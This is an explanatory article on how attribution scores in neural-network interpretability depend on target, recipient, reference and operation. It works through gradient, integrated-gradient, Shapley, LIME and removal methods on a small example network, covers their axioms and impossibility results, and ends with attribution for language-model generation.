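# What "attribution" means in interpretability research: inputs, neurons and model components

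## What does an attribution score say?

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its most common tools is the attribution score, a number for how much one item contributes to some quantity that the network computes. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph "labrador retriever", a researcher may want to know how much each pixel contributed to that label. They may also want to know how much a detector inside the network contributed, such as the floppy-ear detector that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) examined in the image network GoogLeNet. Or they may ask which pixels activated the floppy-ear detector. Researchers call all of these "attribution", although the answers need not agree and often come from different formulas.

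### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the values in a table's columns, or numerical codes for pieces of text. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, and attribution usually starts with a trained network and one particular input.

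A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) accepts either logits or probabilities as the output to explain, but the choice can change the attribution scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah's group, describes logits as the evidence for each class and notes that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. So a pixel that only lowers the logit for "cat" will count towards the probability of "dog" but not towards the logit for "dog".

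A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that a quantity depends on. Each slope gives how fast the quantity changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, which can confuse newcomers. Training uses the slopes of the network's error with respect to the weights, while attribution, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out, uses the slopes of a chosen output with respect to the inputs.

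Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over its own position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are small ordinary networks that work on one position at a time, and the "neurons" of a language model are usually their hidden units. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one for each token that could come next.

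Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the stream without overwriting it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) writes the stream at position j as a sum, X_j = Σ_k c_kj, where c_kj is the output of component k at that position. Researchers can therefore study one head's output separately, which is much of the reason they score heads and blocks. The transformer is still nonlinear, because each component rescales the stream before using it as input, and attention weights and MLP activations are nonlinear functions of that input. The effect of one term on later layers therefore depends on the other terms.

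### Four choices behind every score

The meaning of an attribution score depends on four things. The *target* is the quantity to explain, such as one output logit or one neuron's activation. The *recipient* is the item that receives the score, such as a pixel, a token, a neuron or an attention head. The *reference* is the baseline or contrasting input used to measure the change in the target. The *operation* is the calculation that produces the score.

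The target and the recipient can be chosen independently. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to the interpretability software library Captum, sorts the library's methods by these two choices. "Primary attribution" scores input features for their contribution to the model's output. "Layer attribution" has the same target but scores the neurons in a hidden layer. "Neuron attribution" also scores input features, but its target is the activation of one hidden neuron.

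The choice of reference matters because an attribution score is nearly always relative to one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x1 × x2, where both inputs equal 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients (a method that averages slopes along the path from the reference to the input) gives each input a score of 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Both sets of scores are correct for the same model, prediction and formula, but they divide up different changes. For images, a common reference is an all-black picture; others include the average of the data or a blurred copy of the input.

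The operations in common use fall into a few families:

- **Gradient.** Take the slope of the target with respect to the recipient at the actual input. Many methods then multiply it by the recipient's own value.
- **Path integral.** Move from the reference to the actual input in small steps and accumulate the slopes along the way.
- **Removal or replacement.** Set the recipient to zero, to an average or to its value from another input, run the network again and record how far the target moved.
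- **Fitted linear model.** Run the network many times with different items switched off, then fit a weighted sum to the results. Each item's weight is its score.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same grouping but counts path integrals among the gradient methods. Some techniques, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, fit less neatly. This method starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. However, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that a common version of it equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which places it closer to the first family.

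Taking the gradient and removing an input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a formula for a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the second ranks higher. But if the person has put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, removing the first would reduce the final capital by 10,500 and removing the second would reduce it by only 1,000, so the first ranks higher. The gradient shows which investment would return more on additional money, while removal shows which one contributed more to the total. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient score local and the removal score global.

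A bare gradient is the slope at one point, so it involves no comparison with a reference.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and ask researchers to report their assumptions along with the scores. They list five: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing a quantity back through the layers. The list doesn't include the target or the recipient, and doesn't need to, because the survey covers only input features and the model's prediction. When attribution also covers neurons and attention heads, researchers must choose the target and recipient too, and need to state those choices first.

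### Older names and the 2017 definition

The practice is much older than the word "attribution". In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky looked for unneeded units to trim from a network. They defined the "relevance" of an input or hidden unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they gave each unit a coefficient, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and estimated relevance from the slope of the error at 1. They therefore used "relevance" for both the effect of removing a unit and a gradient-based estimate of that effect.

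The measure revealed differences in relevance that the weights did not show. In one test, input A was enough to solve the task, but the network still put sizeable weights on inputs B and C, 1.23 and 0.83 against 3.15 for A. The relevance of A was 5.36 and that of C was 0.06. Another of Mozer and Smolensky's tests shows that relevance can depend heavily on the target, in this case the measure of error. A network with two hidden units had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or in the exceptional case that all four inputs were off. With a linear measure of error, the unit for the general rule had an estimated relevance of 1.49 and the unit for the exception 0.17. With the usual squared error, the unit for the exception scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. Their explanation is that squared error badly understates relevance where the output is already nearly right, and the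 exception was always the last case the network learned.

A year later, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used "saliency" for a similar quantity, the change in the training objective caused by deleting a single weight. They estimated it as half the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight, times the weight squared. On a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 free parameters, the estimate matched the actual change well until they had deleted about 800 parameters.

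In both of these papers the target is error over a whole training set, but later work turned to single predictions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" for one data point as the derivative of the probability that the predicted class is wrong. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues revived the term "saliency" for image classifiers, but their saliency map shows the absolute size of the first derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which has little in common with Le Cun's quantity. Others called such pictures "sensitivity maps", and "relevance", "contribution" and "importance" were also used. *Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that the young field had no standard terminology and that attribution had even been called "feature visualization". The terms varied partly because researchers in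 language processing and in computer vision studied related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, as largely separate lines of work (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the definition of attribution that many later papers cite. For a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x1, …, xn) and a baseline input x′, an attribution of the prediction at x relative to x′ is a vector (a1, …, an), where each a_i is the contribution of x_i to F(x). Informally, they say that attribution assigns "the blame (or credit)" for the output to the input features. They argue that a baseline is needed because when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline input represents the absence of the cause.

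This definition specifies the target (the prediction) and the recipients (input features), and it requires a reference. It leaves the operation open because it does not define "contribution", which Sundararajan and colleagues then narrow down with a set of axioms. The definition is also stricter than common usage. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) objects that it excludes every method without a baseline. That would exclude plain gradients, which people had been calling saliency for years.

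Researchers also came to use "attribution" for more than inputs. In 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* described attribution as a way of explaining relationships between neurons, and applied it between hidden layers as well as from hidden layers to output classes. It argued that a pixel is a poor unit of explanation because its meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and is remote from an idea like "dog". It calculated attribution by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. By 2025 Zhang and colleagues were using "attribution score" for input features, internal components and training examples, with the scoring of training examples called data attribution.

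### A network small enough to check by hand

The differences are easier to see with numbers. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = x1

F = h1 × h2

The first hidden neuron is a ReLU unit with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless the inputs sum to more than 1. The second neuron copies x1, and the output is the product of the two activations. A standard neuron only adds its weighted inputs, but real models also contain products. Attention heads multiply values by attention weights, and the MLP blocks in many transformers multiply one activation by another. Ancona and colleagues use a similar network, ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2), as an example where the scores from one well-known method do not add up to the change in the output.

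The actual input is x1 = x2 = 1 and the reference is (0, 0). At the actual input, h1 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h2 = 1, so F = 1. At the reference, the sum inside h1 is −1, so the ReLU returns 0, and h2 and F are also 0. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is also useful.

| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
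| Actual input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F rises from 0 to 1 along a straight line from the reference to the input, and all of the increase occurs in the second half, after h1 has switched on. Three quarters of the way along, for instance, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.75 and F = 0.375. The two inputs have equal values, but x1 affects the output through both hidden neurons, while x2 affects it only through h1.

With the reference fixed at (0, 0) and the operation still to choose, one can ask three questions about this network:

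1. Which input made F equal 1? The target is F and the recipients are x1 and x2. This is input attribution.
2. Which neuron made F equal 1? The target is still F, but the recipients are h1 and h2. This is output-to-neuron attribution.
3. Which input made h1 equal 1? The target is now h1 and the recipients are x1 and x2 again. This is neuron-to-input attribution.

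## How are predictions attributed to inputs?

The standard methods score the small network's two inputs in at least four different ways. They all use F as the target, and those that need a reference use (0, 0), so the differences come entirely from the operation.

### Gradient and gradient × input

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂x_i, at the actual input. Near (1, 1) the ReLU is on, so F = (x1 + x2 − 1) × x1. At (1, 1), the slope with respect to x1 is 2x1 + x2 − 1 = 2, and the slope with respect to x2 is x1 = 1. Raising x1 by 0.01 would raise F by about 0.02, and raising x2 by the same amount would raise F by 0.01. The slope for x1 is steeper because x1 acts through both hidden neurons.

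A gradient depends on the units of the input. If a loan model took income in cents instead of euros, the slope per unit would be a hundred times smaller, although the model would make the same decisions. Multiplying the slope by the input's value cancels this out, and the result is gradient × input:

score_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. Engineers already inspect them when debugging linear models, so Sundararajan and colleagues consider the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks. In the small network both inputs equal 1, so the scores are again 2 and 1. They add up to 3, although F rose by only 1. The scores would add up to the rise in F if the slope at the actual input had held all the way from zero, but F was flat for the first half.

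### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole route from the reference x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered so far. In the small network, both inputs equal α along the route. Until α reaches 0.5, the first hidden neuron is off and both slopes are zero. After that, the slopes are 3α − 1 for x1 and α for x2. Integrating them from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.625 for x1 and 0.375 for x2, which add up to 1, the rise in F. For a real network, software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

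### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Removal scores an input by how far the output falls when that input alone is reset to its reference value. Captum calls this feature ablation, and uses "occlusion" for the version that covers rectangular patches of an image and averages the results where patches overlap. In the small network, F falls from 1 to 0 if either input is set to 0, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output, because each removal eliminates the whole output. Removal can also understate the inputs' contributions. If the model were max(x1, x2), with both inputs at 1, removing either one would change nothing and both scores would be 0.

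Shapley values avoid both problems by removing inputs in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and let n be the number of inputs. The score of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the inputs already there. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs arrive in random order. In the small network, if x1 arrives first, F stays at 0 until x2 arrives and raises it to 1. If x2 arrives first, x1 gets the credit. The average is 0.5 for each.

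*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects IG to Shapley values by splitting each input's change into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values approach IG, provided the function is smooth. The ordinary Shapley calculation uses only the corners of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the small network behaves like a logical AND and treats its two inputs alike. IG follows the diagonal, so it also counts the extra effect of x1 through the second neuron.

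LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) belongs to the family of fitted linear models. From runs with different inputs switched off, it finds the weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [ F(z) − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_i ]²

where z_i is 1 if input i is on and 0 if it is off, and π(z) gives more importance to cases that resemble the actual input. The scores depend on π. For the small network, equal importance for all four on-off combinations gives 0.5 for each input. Halving the importance for every input switched off gives two thirds for each. KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, is the same regression with π chosen so that the weights come out as Shapley values. LIME can also draw its samples from small random noise around the input. On this network the weights would then be close to the gradient, 2 and 1.

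| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 | What would each input account for if its present slope had held all the way from zero? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | How much of the rise in F came from each input as both rose together? |
| Removing one input | 1 | 1 | 2 | How far would F fall if this input alone went back to its reference value? |
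| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | How much does each input add on average, over all orders of arrival? |

### Sensitivity against contribution

The most important difference between these methods is whether they measure sensitivity or contribution, as in Ancona and colleagues' example of two investments. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input moved slightly from its current value. Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values measure contribution, which is an input's share of a change in the output that has already happened.

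Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the gradient and integrated gradients (IG) disagree. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 0 and IG is 1. They present this as a failure of the gradient, since the output changed and x is the only input. Zero is wrong as a measure of x's contribution, but it is right as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change to x at 2 doesn't affect the output.

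The property that the gradient lacks here is confusingly called "sensitivity". It is one of several axioms, or formal requirements, that researchers use to judge attribution methods.

### The axioms

*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the change in the output between the reference and the actual input:

Σ_i a_i = F(x) − F(x′)

IG and Shapley values satisfy completeness, while gradient × input and removal do not, as the sums in the table show. Completeness matters when people use the scores as amounts, for example to break down an insurance premium. But it only constrains the total, so scores of 100 and −99 would also be complete for the small network.

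The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues defines *sensitivity* in two parts. Under part (a), if the input and the reference differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Under part (b), a feature the function does not depend on must get zero. Others use the word for only one of the parts. For example, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a method "sensitive" if it satisfies (b). Captum's "sensitivity" metric instead measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

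*Implementation invariance* requires a method to give identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internals differ. Gradients have this property, and so does IG, which uses only gradients of the overall function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also counts SHAP (the best-known family of Shapley methods for models) and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, as implementation invariant. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lacks this property, as does DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences backwards.

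Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley formula layer by layer, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. One example is the product x1 × x2 × x3, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, Deep SHAP gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values for the function as a whole are 1/3 each.

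Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Two equally accurate networks can be different functions, so different attribution maps may be correct for each. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings and differed only in their random starting point. Their attribution maps correlated at just 0.52 on average, and the study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect better, though the axiom doesn't cover networks that are different functions. The variation is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn about hearts from the maps. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, also found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public tabular datasets, and trace the problem to correlated features.

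The axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues add linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores) and show that IG is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. But averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can satisfy the same axioms. For the function min(x1, x2), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, IG gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

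Sundararajan and Najmi found further axioms that distinguish IG from Shapley values. Only IG satisfies proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the inputs if the output depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ with inputs 5 and 1, IG gives 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Shapley values satisfy a different axiom, demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score doesn't fall either. This theory gives no reason to prefer either method unless one already prefers one of these two axioms.

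### One Shapley formula, several quantities

Even the name "Shapley value" doesn't pin down a number. The formula needs v(S), the output when some inputs are absent, and a model usually cannot run on half an input. Someone has to decide what fills the gaps. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several choices:

- **A single reference.** Absent features take their values from one chosen input, so v(S) = F(x_S, x′_rest). This is the version in the table above.
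- **Intervening.** Absent features take their values from many references drawn from the data, and v(S) is the average output. The draw ignores the values of the features that are present.
- **Conditioning.** v(S) is the average output over only those cases in the data that match the actual input on the features in S, written E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

Intervening and conditioning give the same attributions when the features are independent, but can give very different ones when the features are correlated. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is y² and doesn't use the second feature, x. The data consist almost entirely of the (x, y) pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers, with a very rare (5, 5). The output for the rare pair is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Intervening attributes the whole difference of 22.5 to y. Conditioning attributes 11.25 to each feature,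 because knowing that x is 5 is enough to tell that y is 5 as well.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to records of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditioning on the training data gave all seven non-zero scores. Conditioning can also erase real differences between features. If none of an input's values occurs elsewhere in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, every feature gets the same score no matter what the model does.

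This makes conditioning a poor choice for checking whether a model uses, say, an applicant's sex. Intervening also has a drawback, because it tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x = 1 with y = 5 in the example. The scores then depend partly on how the model behaves in cases that don't matter. Conditioning is better suited to finding out what an observer can infer about the prediction from a feature's value. The label "SHAP" covers both methods. The original definition used conditioning, but as Sarpong and Commey point out, KernelSHAP intervenes by default, and TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, offers either.

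The target of an attribution can be just as unclear. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why Dog?". Fur texture may help tell the two breeds apart but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. A heatmap with no stated target could be an answer to any of these questions.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

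Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences from attribution scores are unreliable for a large class of methods that includes IG and SHAP. The first is that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output. The second is that a feature with a score of zero has no effect.

The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score is the score its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the reference has some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with freely chosen straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU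 networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

The conclusion concerns counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would do if a feature were different. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution scores alone whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Any decision rule has a worst-case success rate on models where the answer is "raises" and another on models where it is "lowers". Flipping a coin gives 50% on both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can make the two rates add up to more than 100%, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin flip.

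An example with a single feature shows why. Let the reference be 0, the actual input 1, and consider three models whose output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily, the second's reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat, and the third's climbs to 2 halfway and then falls to 1. Under completeness, the feature's score is 1 in all three models. But a small increase from the actual input raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The proof generalises this example by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any desired score, a rich enough class of models contains one with both.

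Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the worst-case result is not limited to rare models. For a simple family of one-feature models, a·x^n − x with a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time at a typical setting. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and checked the scores against what happened when they varied each feature directly. In almost all experiments, SHAP and IG were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying whether a feature mattered locally at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME often did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

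The theorem doesn't rule out every way of learning about a model's behaviour. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. If the question is about a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers it reliably, while complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on a distant reference. Users can also always skip attribution and query the model directly, changing the feature many times and looking at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a smooth enough model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the user's actual question.

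IG and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as a proof that the two "cannot coexist". (Their own impossibility result uses "complete" in another sense, for a ranking that puts every pair of features in order.) The theorem also doesn't make the scores wrong as measures of contribution. In the three-model example, a score of 1 correctly accounts for how the output got from 0 to 1 each time, but treating it as a forecast is an error. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which is the kind of inference the theorem undermines.

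### Do the scores follow what the model learned?

Input attribution is also commonly used to catch models that rely on the wrong features. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the classifier turned out to have learned to use it as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

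One study trained image classifiers on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, a pale, see-through watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart. In the third setting, the training pictures had no watermark. The classifiers in the confounded setting learned to rely on the watermark. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. The classifiers from the balanced setting scored about 0.89 in both cases.

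Clark and colleagues then applied five methods: IG, Gradient SHAP (which averages IG-style calculations over random references), two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, a modified gradient that passes only positive values backwards. For each picture they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole picture. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels got twice the usual importance. For cat pictures with the watermark, the averages were:

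| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The highest values belong to models trained without watermarks. If the scores tracked what the models had learned about cats and dogs, the first column should stand out instead. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a real clue or a useless one in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, gave 1.79 on the same pictures.

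A further test reversed the colour coding, giving bright pixels low numbers and dark pixels high ones. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present. IG did the same in the confounded and balanced settings. Judging by the formulas, one likely reason is that IG with a reference of zero multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's value, so a bright watermark gets a large multiplier under the first coding and a small one under the second. Reversing the coding also turns the reference from a black picture into a white one, so the scores changed partly because the methods were comparing each picture with a different reference.

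Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect what stands out in the picture. The evidence supports this well as a warning, but some of it allows a milder reading. Models that had never seen a watermark were somewhat less accurate on pictures that had one, scoring 0.85 on the confounded test pictures and 0.90 on clean ones. The watermark evidently affected their output, so a measure of contribution should reflect that effect, whether or not the watermark helps distinguish cats from dogs. The analysis also used absolute values, which discard the direction of each score. A model that had learned "watermark means dog" might differ from the others mainly in the direction of its scores.

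Even a linear model can use a feature that is uninformative about the target. Suppose one feature is a signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so their weights are equally large, even though the second feature has no relation to the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP, IG and LRP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. These scores are correct for someone asking what the model computes, but misleading for someone asking which features carry information about a disease.

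Even on the milder reading, a user who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell whether the model has learned to rely on it, because a difference of 2% to 3% is far too small. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the methods at their default settings. But a second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a similar result with overall brightness in place of the watermark. For every method except deconvolution, the importance assigned to the lightness channel followed the brightness of the test picture, whatever the model had learned. In both experiments, the shortcut did show up clearly when the researchers broke the link between the clue and the label and measured the loss of accuracy.

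## What counts as the input when a model generates text?

The image classifiers in those experiments each received one picture and produced one set of class scores, so nobody had to ask what the input was. A language model produces its response one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next step. If x is the prompt and y_1, …, y_T are the tokens of the response, the probability of the response is

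p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Every generated token except the last is an output at one step and an input at later steps. Any input attribution method can explain a single step, but researchers have to decide whether the model's own earlier tokens can receive scores. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues explain in *Inseq* (2023) that attribution for a classifier gives one score per input token, while attribution for generated text gives a table with a score for every input token at every generated token.

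### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until researchers specify the question. The main example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." The generated words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", since an adjective is likely to come next. But the French word means black because of the English word "black". Integrated gradients (IG) can support either answer, depending on the setting:

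| Setting | Quantity to explain | Tokens that can receive scores | Tokens that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | None |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Span-level | Log-probability of the whole French sentence | Prompt | The French sentence |

In the local setting most of the score goes to "Le chien est", and in the prompt-conditioned setting most of it goes to "black". Nguyen calls such a setting an Attribution Contract and defines it by five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

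- **Score.** The number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning.** The variables that stay fixed during the calculation.
- **Output.** The piece of output to explain, such as one token or a whole passage.
- **Process.** The way the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- **Eligible features.** The items that can receive attribution.

The score and the output together form the target, and the eligible features are the recipients. The score has to be chosen because a passage of text is not a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, investigate several functions that turn text into a number, which they call "scalarizers". The contract does not specify the operation, so Nguyen recommends evaluating each method together with a contract.

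A fixed token stays in the model's input at its actual value, and the attribution method does not vary it. With IG, this means giving the token the same embedding in the reference as in the actual input, so its score is exactly zero. Nguyen fixes the generated tokens this way. Fixing a token can also change the other tokens' scores. In the small network, suppose that x2 is a prompt token and x1 is a token the model has already generated. When both rise from 0 to 1, IG gives x2 a score of 0.375. If x1 stays fixed at 1, the network reduces to F = x2, and x2 gets a score of 1.

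### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating scores on the model's own tokens as if they explained the influence of the prompt. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that is not in the document. A developer runs an attribution method on the invented word and finds high scores for the words just before it in the summary and low scores for the document. These scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always do. The developer therefore can't conclude from them that the document had nothing to do with the error.

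To find out which part of the document contributed to the error, the developer should hold the summary text before the invented word constant and score only the document. The choice of what to score affects the repair, because scoring the document may identify a misleading passage, while a high score for earlier words in the summary suggests changing how the model generates text.

Holding the earlier text constant also has a drawback. If the document caused an error in the first sentence of the summary and the fourth sentence repeats it, the document may get a low score for the repetition because its influence passed through the first sentence, which the calculation holds constant. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that prompt-conditioned scores add up only to the prompt's contribution given the text already generated.

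### How much the choices matter

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using the first 120 validation questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. Nguyen applied IG to the token embeddings, with all zeros as the reference and the logit of each generated token as the target.

In the local setting, the model's own tokens received 29% of the total attribution (ignoring signs), compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the structure of the conversation, much of it to the beginning-of-text token. A large part of these scores therefore doesn't reflect the prompt's influence. The 29% probably depends on the length of the answer, since longer answers give the model more of its own tokens to draw on.

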